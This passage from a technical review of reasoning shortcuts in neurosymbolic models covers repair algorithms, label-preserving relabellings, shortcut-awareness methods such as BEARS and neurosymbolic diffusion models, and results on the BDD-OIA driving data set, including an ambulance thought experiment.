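| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |
| CLE4EVR (pairs of objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

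Each search took between 0.29 and 0.53 seconds, so worst-case hardness wasn't an obstacle at this size. Takemura and colleagues say that countrss goes through every possible combination of true concepts. For Kandinsky, with 18 concepts of three values each, that would be about 387 million combinations. Their encoding instead starts from a small set of conditions, and for Kandinsky they also cut the number of concepts from 18 to 8.

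On the digit tasks, annotating one or two concepts is enough. The two for MNIST-EvenOdd are consistent with the earlier finding that annotating the 4s and 9s removes every shortcut. On BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, however, the repair fixes every concept, which amounts to annotating all of them.

The two failures are puzzling because the algorithm, as described, fixes a new concept every round, so it must finish within 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA. Takemura and colleagues report no success within 100 rounds. They suggest that the SDD-OIA failure is consistent with the NP-hardness result, but that result is about finding the smallest repair, and fixing all the concepts always works. The implementation may be the cause.

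The counts for the last four tasks are also weak evidence about the full data sets, because the conditions came from two to eight hand-made examples per task. More examples can only remove solutions, so a count of zero would have held for the full training data too, but a count of 10,000 might fall sharply.

### Relabellings that preserve the rules

Some shortcuts can be turned into one another by relabelling the concept values. In the three-digit example, replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 turns each solution into the next, so this one relabelling accounts for both shortcuts, and fixing a single digit removes them both. Takemura and colleagues therefore look for automorphisms, their term for relabellings that turn every solution into a solution.

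Their definition applies one relabelling to every concept, so all concepts must share the same set of values. That makes sense for digits, but a CLE4EVR image shows two objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* points out that the definition doesn't fit such tasks unless someone first translates all attributes into a common set of values, and that the result depends on the translation.

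The paper demonstrates this with CLE4EVR's rule that the two objects must match in colour, shape and material. Leaving size aside, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations satisfy the rule. The simplest translation numbers the values of each attribute in the order a configuration file lists them. Only one common relabelling then preserves the rule, apart from leaving everything unchanged. It swaps red with blue, rubber with metal, and cube with star, and leaves the third shape, toroid, as it is. This splits the 12 combinations into six pairs, so 60 of the 66 possible pairs of combinations, or 90.91%, have no relabelling that connects them. Listing the shapes in a different order can change which shape stays the same, although the rule treats all three alike.

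With a separate relabelling for each attribute, all 12 combinations form one group and the figure falls to 0%. This result is more sensible because the rule doesn't favour any colour, shape or material. Even at 0%, the task still has shortcuts. A pair of red rubber cubes has the same label as a pair of blue metal stars, so an extractor that mistakes one pair for the other gets the label right.

For other rules, most of the ambiguity remains unexplained even with a separate relabelling for each concept. The version of Kandinsky in the paper has three objects, of which exactly two must match in shape and colour. No relabelling that preserves this rule can change which two objects match, so 81.99% of the pairs of valid combinations have no relabelling that connects them. In the driving rules, 812,250 of about a million combinations of 20 yes-or-no concepts lead to the decision to stop and not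 turn. The only relabelling that preserves this decision inverts a concept called "follow", which has no effect on any action, so relabelling explains almost none of the ambiguity in the driving task.

### Which shortcuts training produces

We can't tell from a list of possible shortcuts which ones a network will learn. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* compares what the rules' symmetries permit with what an architecture can realize and what training selects. It uses sums and products of two digits, with ten trained models for each task. Seventeen sums and 32 products can each come from more than one ordered pair of digits.

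For 48 of these 49 labels, relabelling the left and right digits separately can turn any pair into any other with the same label. The product 12, for example, comes from (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2), where each left digit pairs with exactly one right digit. The exception is the product 0. Swapping 0 and 7 on the right turns (0, 0) into (0, 7), which still gives 0, but also turns (5, 0) into (5, 7), which gives 35.

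A shared extractor has less freedom because it has to relabel both digits in the same way. It can't turn (2, 2) into (1, 3), although both pairs add up to 4. Twelve more labels can come from either two equal digits or two different ones, namely the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36. If this kind of ambiguity were enough to produce errors, some should appear at these labels too.

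In 40,000 evaluations, the models gave the right label with wrong digits 94 times, always when the product was 0. Changing the rule so that 7 took the role of zero moved all of these errors to the new label. Models with two independent networks made 101 such errors, again only when the product was 0.

Chance misreadings are a simpler explanation for most of this pattern. If one digit is a 0, the model can misread the other and still get the product right. With any sum or any other product, it has to misread both digits in a way that leaves the answer unchanged. Simulated errors, drawn independently at each model's error rates, also concentrated at the product 0. The simulation gave 6.2 errors per model, compared with 9.4 in the real models, so chance accounts for about two thirds of the real models' errors.

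The paper calls these errors shortcuts, but they are occasional misreadings, not a remapping that affects every image of a digit. No relabelling of the digits preserves all sums or all products, even with a different relabelling for each position.

In a second experiment, which used CLE4EVR's rule with synthetic inputs, symmetry accounted for all 20,223 errors that preserved the label. This was certain in advance, because relabellings connect all the combinations that satisfy the rule. The result confirms that the calculation is consistent, but doesn't test whether symmetries predict what networks learn.

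On MNIST-EvenOdd, the rules give no reason to expect one remapping over another. The outcome depends on the images, the starting weights and the course of training, none of which these checks cover. Finding out which of the 36 remappings, if any, a trained network has learned still requires comparing its predictions with annotated digits.

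## Exclusive-or of two bits: representing what the model cannot know

MNIST-EvenOdd has shortcuts because most digit pairs are missing from its training data. Exclusive-or of two bits has one even when the data contain every pair. The input is two MNIST images that each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. If a shared extractor reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, matching digits still match and different digits still differ. The partial risk is 0, but the classification risk is 100%. (Calculations without a named source are again direct ones, not published results.)

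The only other errors a shared extractor can make are to read every image as 0 or every image as 1. Both would give the label 0 every time, so the swap is the only shortcut. Inverting both bits leaves the label unchanged, which is also why the rule violates M-unambiguity. With three bits, inverting all of them changes whether the number of ones is odd, so a shared extractor had no shortcut in that case.

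A joint extractor can read each of the four pairs of bits in two ways without changing the label, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. A misread pair always has both bits wrong. If the four pairs are equally common, the classification risk of each of the 16 remappings is therefore 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 models with a shared extractor on this task. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 did so while reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. The mean concept accuracy was 45%, but each model got either nearly all the digits right or nearly all of them wrong.

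### Shortcut awareness

If the labels can't determine which remapping is correct, a model can still express its uncertainty. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as an alternative to removing shortcuts. The paper requires a model to be accurate and confident on concepts that shortcuts don't affect, and to have low confidence on concepts that they do. The model must also keep predicting the labels well, without relying on expensive concept annotations.

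For the input (1, 0), an aware model gives a probability of one half to (1, 0) and one half to (0, 1). Both pairs have the label 1, so the model gives that label a probability of 1. For (1, 1), the model divides its probability between (1, 1) and (0, 0).

An aware model is more useful when someone reuses its digit predictions for another task, such as AND, where the answer is 1 only if both digits are 1. For (1, 1), a model that has learned the swap outputs 0 with full confidence, whereas an aware model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the user can see that the answer is uncertain. For (1, 0), the aware model still outputs 0 with certainty, because both of its candidate pairs contain a 0. It can do this because it represents which pairs are possible, not just that each digit is uncertain.

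Marconato and colleagues formalize this aim as maximizing the entropy of the predicted concepts, given the true ones, among all extractors that predict the labels correctly. In exclusive-or, this entropy is 0 for the swap and ln 2, or about 0.69, for the even split. The entropy maximization used in digit addition is different because it rewards using all ten digits equally often across the data set. A model can do that and still have full confidence in each reading.

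Researchers mostly measure awareness with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and average the differences, weighted by group size. The error is 100% for a model that is always certain and always wrong, and zero for one that gives each reading a probability of 50% and is right half the time. Calculating the error for concepts requires concept annotations, at least in a test set.

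### Why independent bits can't express the doubt

Most neurosymbolic models give each concept its own probability and multiply these to get the probability of a combination. To be aware on (1, 0), such a model would have to give each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1. It would then give 0.25 to every pair, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), which have the wrong label, so the correct label would get only 0.5.

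Other probabilities don't solve the problem. If the left bit is 1 with probability p and the right bit with probability q, then

p(label 1) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

which equals 1 only if one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. An independent model can therefore get the label fully right only by committing to one of the two readings. It also can't move gradually from the wrong reading to the right one without getting worse at the task. With p = t and q = 1 − t, the probability of the label is t² + (1 − t)², which falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway and then rises to 1 again.

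In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. The usual loss functions bias independent models toward overconfidence, and the minima of these functions are usually disconnected.

The 2025 paper states when an independent model can be aware of shortcuts. For a set of remappings that all preserve the labels, Van Krieken and colleagues use the term "confusion set" for all the combinations to which the remappings send one true combination. An independent model can give weight to all the remappings at once only if, in each confusion set, some concepts have fixed values, the others are completely free, and every resulting combination has the correct label. In exclusive-or, the confusion set of (1, 0) contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither bit has a fixed value, so both would have to be free, but that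 would also allow (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label.

This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. An independent model can represent every possible weighting of the remappings exactly when each confusion set contains either one combination or two that differ in a single concept. The theorems assume yes-or-no concepts, inputs that determine their concepts, and concepts that determine the label. They place no limit on the network apart from independence, so a larger network wouldn't help.

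An independent model can be aware if, for example, the label is just the left bit. It can give the correct value of the left bit a probability of 1 and each value of the right bit a probability of 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues don't consider such rules meaningful in practice, because the label supervises some concepts perfectly and the others not at all. A rule such as "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" is more typical. Suppose one remapping maps pedestrians to red lights and another maps them correctly. An independent model that gives each concept a probability of 0.5 also gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, and so to not having to stop.

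Assuming that concepts are independent can cause problems even without shortcuts. If something blocks part of a car's view, the image doesn't determine all the concepts, and their correct probabilities may depend on one another.

### Flexible models and the choice of loss

Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence isn't a problem for neurosymbolic learning. Their task uses the same images but labels a pair 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise. Van Krieken and colleagues object that this task has no shortcuts for a shared extractor. Only (1, 1) is labeled 0, so a shared extractor can learn to recognize a 1 from these pairs. If it then sees a 1 in a pair labeled 1, the other digit must be a 0.

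They compared three kinds of model on this task and on exclusive-or. The independent model is a shared extractor. The joint model has one output for each of the four pairs, and the autoregressive model first reads the left digit and then the right one, given its reading of the left. The last two can represent the even split, but the ordinary loss doesn't favour it. For the label 1 in exclusive-or, that loss is −ln(p(0, 1) + p(1, 0)), which is zero however the model divides the probability. They therefore also tried a loss with a uniform target,

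−½ [ ln 2p(0, 1) + ln 2p(1, 0) ],

which is zero only if both pairs have a probability of one half. For other rules, it averages over all combinations that fit the label.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 runs, in percent. All the models listed predicted more than 99.7% of the labels correctly.

| Model and loss | Exclusive-or: concept accuracy | Exclusive-or: calibration error | "Not both 1": concept accuracy | "Not both 1": calibration error |
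|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 45.01 ± 50.96 | 54.96 ± 49.55 | 99.87 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Joint, ordinary | 53.55 ± 15.04 | 45.03 ± 15.47 | 69.32 ± 5.73 | 29.74 ± 6.10 |
| Joint, uniform target | 45.61 ± 7.22 | 6.62 ± 5.78 | 75.73 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Autoregressive, ordinary | 45.00 ± 50.97 | 54.97 ± 49.66 | 99.91 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 50.99 ± 12.61 | 10.24 ± 7.06 | 88.83 ± 0.10 | 14.98 ± 1.52 |

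On exclusive-or, the autoregressive model trained with the ordinary loss was as overconfident as the independent model, despite being more flexible. Only the uniform target reduced the calibration error. That target doesn't work for an independent model, which gives every bit a probability of 0.5 whatever the image shows and predicted only 51.47% of the labels correctly.

The uniform target reduced digit accuracy on the other task, where the labels determine the digits. Three pairs have the label 1 in that task, and the target gives each a probability of one third, so each digit is a 0 with probability two thirds. A model that learns this perfectly reads all three pairs as (0, 0). If the four pairs are equally common, it gets 75% of the digits right, close to the joint model's 75.73%. The joint model is well calibrated but uncertain about digits that could have been determined from the training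 data as a whole. Shortcut awareness means being uncertain about exactly the concepts that the labels and rules leave undetermined, and a target based on one label at a time can make a model uncertain about more than those. The autoregressive model did better, probably because it reuses one digit classifier for both images, but no combination of model and loss was best on both tasks.

### BEARS: an ensemble that disagrees about concepts

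BEARS, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", keeps the independent models but averages several of them. In exclusive-or, one model could classify the digits correctly while another classifies 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. For (1, 0), the first assigns probability one to (1, 0) and the second assigns it to (0, 1). Their average assigns one half to each pair, so the bits are no longer independent under the average. Neither model assigns any probability to (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the label remains correct.

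Chance alone may not produce this disagreement, so BEARS trains the members one after another. It trains the first in the usual way. Each later member maximizes

ln p(y | x) + γ₁ × KL(member ‖ average) + γ₂ × entropy(member).

The first term rewards correct labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the member's concept probabilities are from the average of all members so far, including itself. If the first two members both read (1, 0) correctly, the divergence is 0. If the second instead reads it as (0, 1), the divergence is ln 2, the highest possible value for two members. Learning the swap therefore increases the second member's divergence without reducing its reward for correct labels. The third term rewards uncertainty within a single member. Marconato and colleagues set its weight to zero on the digit tasks, where it made hardly any difference.

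The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need careful tuning. If they are too small, the members tend to converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members differ but may predict the labels poorly. In theory, an ensemble needs at most as many members as there are remappings that fit the labels, but that number can be very large. Marconato and colleagues used five members for digits and coloured shapes and 20 for driving. Five equally weighted members can get no closer to the even split in exclusive-or than 60% to 40%.

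BEARS was tested with DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half, the addition task with digits from 0 to 4 and only four sums. Without BEARS, the models correctly predicted at least 90% of the labels but only about 43% of the digits, and their concept calibration errors were 69% to 71%. BEARS reduced these errors to 36% to 38%. On digit pairs that didn't occur in training, it reduced them from 87% or 88% to 32% to 38%.

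Either of the two shortcuts in MNIST-Half produces an accuracy of 43%. Both read 0 and 1 correctly and misread every 2, 3 and 4. The four sums come from seven ordered pairs of digits, and three sevenths of those digits are 0 or 1. BEARS was confident only when it predicted a 0. Although images of a 1 aren't ambiguous, a predicted 1 may be wrong because one of the shortcuts reads a 3 as a 1.

### Results on driving scenes

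For a more realistic test, Marconato and colleagues used the driving data set BDD-OIA. They applied BEARS only to DeepProbLog, the one model of the three that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules. Without BEARS, DeepProbLog had a mean F1 score of 72% on the actions but only 34% on the concepts. The table shows the concept calibration error in percent, for all concepts and for the groups of concepts behind each action.

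| Method | All concepts | Forward and stop | Turn right | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 84 | 75 | 79 | 59 |
| With dropout at test time | 83 | 72 | 76 | 55 |
| With Laplace approximation | 85 | 84 | 87 | 67 |
| With probabilistic concepts | 68 | 26 | 26 | 11 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 79 | 62 | 71 | 37 |
| With BEARS | 58 | 14 | 10 | 2 |

BEARS had the lowest error in every column. The method with probabilistic concepts, which predicts a normal distribution for each concept, came second. Dropout averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network, and the Laplace approximation uses small variations of the trained weights. Both stay close to a single trained network, but different shortcuts usually require very different networks.

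For BEARS, the figure for all concepts is higher than all three group figures, so Marconato and colleagues can't have calculated it by averaging them. The fall from 84% to 58% is therefore a safer summary than the much lower group errors, though even at 58% the model is far from calibrated.

BEARS needs more computation as the number of members grows, because each member needs its own training run. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth member took almost seven times as long as one for plain DeepProbLog, because the loss also depends on the earlier members' predictions.

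### Diffusion models: filling in concepts one at a time

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), replaces the ensemble with one model that builds a combination of concept values in stages. Every concept starts masked, meaning its value is blank. A network takes the input and any concepts already filled in, predicts the missing ones, and keeps some of its predictions. It repeats this until no blanks remain.

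For the input (1, 0), suppose the model fills in the left bit first. It gives 0 and 1 equal probability and draws one. If it draws a 1, it then predicts with certainty that the right bit is 0, and if it draws a 0, it predicts with certainty that the right bit is 1. Half of the runs end in (1, 0) and half in (0, 1), but none in (1, 1). Within each step, the network treats the concepts as independent, which keeps the calculation manageable. The bits become dependent because the second step uses the result of the first. If the model filled in both bits in the same step, the original problem would return.

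The training data contain no concepts to mask, so the model has to supply its own. It draws a combination that fits the label, masks some of the concepts at random, and tries to restore them. The loss has three parts:

- The concept part rewards the network for restoring the masked values.
- The label part rewards it for completing the concepts in a way that gives the correct label under the rules.
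- The entropy part rewards it for drawing varied combinations that fit the label, so that it doesn't train only on its first guess.

To predict a label for a new input, the model draws many combinations, applies the rules to each, and takes the most frequent answer.

The exact entropy is too hard to compute, so van Krieken and colleagues tried two approximations based on a single prediction step. The conditional version includes only combinations that fit the label, which requires compiling the rules into a circuit. The unconditional version doesn't use the label or require a circuit. The table shows mean results over ten runs, in percent.

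| Method | MNIST-Half: labels | MNIST-Half: concepts | MNIST-Half: calibration error | EvenOdd: labels | EvenOdd: concepts | EvenOdd: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.24 | 42.76 | 69.40 | 70.77 | 0.40 | 81.04 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.62 | 42.88 | 70.61 | 97.38 | 0.33 | 82.18 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.19 | 43.26 | 36.81 | 92.02 | 0.48 | 28.82 |
| BEARS with Semantic Loss | 99.76 | 42.86 | 37.61 | 98.67 | 0.19 | 34.51 |
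| Diffusion, unconditional entropy | 99.12 | 79.41 | 37.93 | 97.52 | 0.36 | 20.91 |
| Diffusion, conditional entropy | 99.10 | 71.16 | 4.62 | 98.27 | 20.33 | 2.62 |

The conditional version is by far the best calibrated, but its higher concept accuracy doesn't mean that it has found the correct remapping. Its accuracy is only slightly higher than that of a model that divides its probability evenly among the remappings that fit the data and then picks a reading at random. On MNIST-Half, where three remappings fit, such a model gets about 62% of the digits right, compared with 71% for the conditional version. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where 36 fit, the figures are about 17% and 20%. Awareness also didn't make the model reliable on new digit pairs. It predicted 28.31% of the new sums correctly on MNIST-Half, compared with 5.81% for DeepProbLog, but only 0.02% on MNIST-EvenOdd.

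On BDD-OIA, the results were closer. BEARS had a concept calibration error of 16.00%, compared with 18.86% for the diffusion model and 38.89% for DeepProbLog. Their mean F1 scores on the actions were 60.80%, 61.67% and 63.71%, respectively. These figures aren't comparable with those in the BEARS paper, because the two sets of DeepProbLog baselines differ considerably.

Diffusion also works on tasks with too many combinations to enumerate. On a map of 30 by 30 cells, it learned the difficulty of crossing each cell from examples of the route with the lowest total difficulty, and found the right route in 97.40% of cases. But it needs either rules that compile into a manageable circuit or a label that splits into parts, such as the cells of a route. It also depends heavily on the weights given to the three parts of the loss.

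### Averaging over relabellings

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, obtain the even split without any further training. They take a trained model and average its prediction over all reversible relabellings of the concepts that leave the label unchanged. In exclusive-or, these are the identity and the swap, so the new probability is

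p_new(1, 0) = ½ [ p(1, 0) + p(0, 1) ].

A model that was certain of (0, 1) now gives probability one half each to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The total probability of each label stays the same, so label accuracy can't fall. More generally, the method gives equal probability to all combinations that these relabellings turn into one another.

The test task was a version of exclusive-or in which the label indicates whether exactly one of two MNIST digits is odd. Of 20 models, 11 learned to read odd digits as even and even digits as odd. Averaging reduced the calibration error from 53.9% to 1.3% and left the label accuracy at 97%. A diffusion model had a calibration error of 6.0%, but two of its 20 runs never learned the task. An independent model trained with the uniform-target loss had a calibration error of 1.6% but predicted only 50.1% of the labels correctly. A low calibration error is therefore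 evidence of awareness only if the model also predicts the labels correctly.

Calibration error can also make a model look worse than it is. An ordinary ensemble of all 20 models had a calibration error of 53.2%, about as bad as a single model. Since 11 of the 20 had learned the swap, the ensemble gave the wrong reading a probability of roughly 55% and chose it every time. A user would see that the ensemble was almost undecided, which is close to the ideal, but calibration error measures only the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, which was zero.

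In another test, the images showed digits from 0 to 5, and the label distinguished only three groups: 0, 1–2 and 3–5. Averaging gave a calibration error of 1.3% on the indistinguishable digits, compared with 2.1% for a diffusion model trained for ten times as many epochs, 5.4% for the uniform-target loss and 10.2% for the best BEARS ensemble that kept its label accuracy. However, averaging received the correct relabellings in advance, while BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn the uncertainty.

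Supplying too many relabellings is noticeable because label accuracy falls. Missing relabellings are harder to detect, since the labels stay correct while the model remains overconfident about some concepts. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf treat the relabellings behind shortcuts as reversible, but in some tasks they aren't. In MNIST-Half, neither shortcut is one-to-one, so averaging over reversible relabellings would leave a confident misreading unchanged.

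Assigning equal probabilities also ignores background knowledge that favours some combinations over others. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead uses an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate, to weight the remappings that preserve the labels. The weights are meant to steer the model before it settles on one remapping. For exclusive-or, the background knowledge would have to distinguish a 0 from a 1 in a way that the rule doesn't.

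### From doubt to correction

Awareness shows which concepts may be wrong but doesn't correct them. BEARS roughly halved calibration error on MNIST-Half but left concept accuracy at 43%. In exclusive-or, even a perfectly aware model can't distinguish an image of a 0 from an image of a 1 without information beyond the labels and rules. Annotations can provide that information, and the model's uncertainty can help someone decide what to annotate.

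Marconato and colleagues tested this with Kandinsky, a data set of coloured shapes. Each example has three images of three objects each, and the label depends on whether the images share a pattern, such as all objects having the same colour. They first gave DeepProbLog the shape and colour of ten red squares, because it couldn't learn the labels without some annotation. It then predicted the labels well, but through a shortcut. In each following round, they annotated the ten objects whose predicted shape and colour had the highest entropy.

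With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 annotated objects. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random. An overconfident model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer even for objects it misclassifies, so its entropy is a poor guide to which annotations would be useful. Label accuracy was high in all cases, so it couldn't have guided the choice either.

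Exclusive-or needs very little annotation. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to distinguish the correct reading of the digits from the swapped one, since both fit the exclusive-or labels. If a shared extractor treated all images of a digit alike, a single labelled 0 would be enough to rule out the swap. But a real network could memorize that one image and still swap all the others.

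## Driving decisions: pedestrians confused with red lights

Just as exclusive-or labels can't distinguish a 0 from a 1, traffic rules may not distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, because a car has to stop for either. The usual test case is BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real driving videos that Yiran Xu and colleagues published in 2020. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and annotations for 21 yes-or-no concepts that give the reasons for an action, such as a green light, a person on the road or a solid line on the left. About 16,000 frames are for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing. Researchers can withhold the concept annotations during training and use them afterwards to check what a model has learned.

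### One way to go and seven ways to stop

A simplified version has three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations therefore means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". A joint extractor has to read the "go" combination correctly, but it can turn each "stop" combination into any of the seven. That gives 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings, of which 823,542 are shortcuts. The AND of three bits gave the same count, because "go" is itself an AND of three conditions. (Calculations without a named source are direct ones here too.)

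In their overview, Marconato and colleagues use a looser rule, under which the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The green light then has no effect, two of the eight combinations mean "go", and 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 remappings fit the labels. Under both rules, an extractor can swap pedestrians and red lights without changing any decision. It can also merge them by reporting both as red lights.

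Both counts assume that all eight combinations occur in training. If no frame shows a red and a green light together, the stricter rule leaves 7⁵ = 16,807 ways to read the other six combinations. This smaller number is not an improvement, because the labels then do not constrain how the extractor reads the two missing combinations.

The full task has more concepts and more rules. "Stop" excludes "move forward", and the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. A left turn requires at least one of three concepts that permit it (a left lane, a green light for turning left, or traffic to follow) and none of three that forbid it (no left lane, an obstacle on the left, or a solid line). Of the 64 combinations of these six concepts, 7 allow the turn and 57 don't. The same numbers apply to right turns. For the remaining concepts, Marconato and colleagues counted 7 combinations that mean "move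 forward", 280 that mean "stop" and one that means neither. Their formula then gives

7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹⁰³

remappings that preserve every label. Even this is an underestimate for a fully joint extractor, because it treats the three groups of concepts separately. On the other hand, it assumes that every combination occurs in training. There are about 1.2 million combinations, and 16,000 frames can contain at most 1.4% of them.

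### What trained models did

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. They chose it, as in the later BEARS experiments, because it guarantees compliance with the rules. A pretrained object detector and another pretrained layer turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, from which one network predicted all 21 concepts together. The table gives mean test-set F1 scores, in percent, for the four actions and the 21 concepts, averaged over ten runs.

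| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy maximization | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DeepProbLog with concept annotations | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Extractor trained only on annotations | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

Concept annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points but lowered its action score by 3. The model in the fifth row, whose extractor was trained on the annotations and then frozen before the rules were applied, had the lowest action score. In digit addition, a shortcut and the correct concepts fit the labels equally well, but here the models with worse concepts predicted actions better. This is probably because many driving concepts are hard to recognize, and a single mistake can change the action. A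 model trained only on actions can use its concepts for whatever predicts the action best.

Missing annotations don't fully explain the low concept scores, since the score stayed near 60% even when every training frame was annotated. By the strict definition, a reasoning shortcut also has the highest possible likelihood, and an action score of about 71% suggests that these models were well short of that. The term therefore applies more loosely here than in the digit examples.

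CBM-AUC, which Sawada and Nakamura designed for this task, uses no traffic rules. It learns the annotated concepts and additional concepts that aren't annotated, and a learned linear layer computes the actions from both. It nearly matched DeepProbLog on the actions and did much better on the concepts. In this comparison, the rules ensured compliance but didn't make the predictions noticeably more accurate.

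In the confusion matrices, each row is a true combination of concepts and each column is a predicted one, so a perfect extractor would fill only the diagonal. For some actions, DeepProbLog without annotations predicted the same combination for every true one, even with entropy maximization. With annotations, the predictions moved much closer to the diagonal, except for left turns. In many frames, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict them as absent.

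In the heading for this experiment, Marconato and colleagues claim that shortcuts are pervasive in real-world tasks. That is a strong claim to base on one data set and one family of models, although the collapse is clear.

### Why remedies for digits do less here

Later work on BDD-OIA has made models less overconfident but hasn't made their concepts reliable. DeepProbLog was still far from calibrated with BEARS, and the pretrained network that Yang and colleagues used may have done little better than a model that predicts every concept is absent. Other researchers have tried prototypes.

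Using one network for both images removed every shortcut in full digit addition. That remedy has no direct counterpart here, because the 21 concepts describe different things about the same frame. In the simplified version, if each of the three outputs could depend only on its own concept (the "red light" output only on whether there is a red light, for example), the correct remapping would be the only one to fit all eight combinations. But to enforce that separation, someone would first have to specify which parts of the frame show traffic lights and which show people, and that is largely what the concepts are meant to capture.

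Entropy maximization works better for digits than for driving. It favors predictions spread evenly over all values, which is about right for the ten digits in MNIST. For a yes-or-no concept such as "pedestrian", an even spread means reporting a pedestrian in half of all frames. Most driving concepts are much rarer than that, so the correct concepts score poorly on entropy.

Reconstruction would require a decoder that rebuilds an entire street scene from 21 yes-or-no answers and some style variables. Marconato and colleagues warn that reconstruction can be difficult for complex inputs, and they report no results for it on BDD-OIA.

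Annotation worked best, but it takes more effort for driving scenes than for digits. The repair algorithm of Takemura and colleagues, for example, had to fix every driving concept. Annotations of real scenes can also be wrong, as they were for the left turns.

Training on a second task could also help, but its rule has to treat pedestrians and red lights differently.

### The ambulance

Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the car's concept extractor in an autonomous ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light, but it must still stop for pedestrians.

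Suppose a person is on the road, there is no red light, and the extractor has learned to swap the two concepts. It outputs a red light and no pedestrian. The car correctly stops. The ambulance ignores the red light and, because the extractor output no pedestrian, drives toward the person. The table compares this extractor with a correct one and with one that merges the two concepts.

| Scene | Car, all three extractors | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts | Ambulance, merged concepts |
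|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light only | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | stop | stop | go |

The car makes the same decisions in all three cases, so testing it would not reveal which extractor it has. In the ambulance, the swap causes one needless stop and one dangerous decision. Merging is worse because the ambulance then never stops for pedestrians.

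Training with the emergency rule would rule out both errors. Suppose each scene had one label for the car and another for the ambulance. Under the stricter rule for the car, the number of remappings would fall from 823,543 to 3³ × 4⁴ = 6,912, all of which identify pedestrians correctly. They can still misidentify traffic lights, but only where the difference affects neither vehicle's decision. The danger arises when the emergency rule is added after training that did not require the extractor to distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

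### Tasks that arrive one after another

The ambulance example is a thought experiment. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato and colleagues tested what happens to shortcut concepts when new tasks arrive, using digits and computer-generated objects instead of street scenes. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks and can store only a few examples from earlier ones. Neural networks trained this way often lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples into the training data for each new task. One version, Dark Experience Replay (DER), also stores the scores the earlier model gave each label and trains the new model to reproduce them.

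The study used three sequences of tasks:

- The nine tasks of MNAdd-Seq cover sums of two digits in increasing order, from 0 and 1 in the first task to 16 and 17 in the last. It has no shortcuts.
- MNAdd-Shortcut has two tasks. The first contains only the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and the second contains all sums of two odd digits.
- CLE4EVR, in its original version, has five tasks. Each image shows two objects, and the model has to decide whether they match in color, shape, both or neither. Each task introduces two new colors and two new shapes, which never appear in the other tasks.

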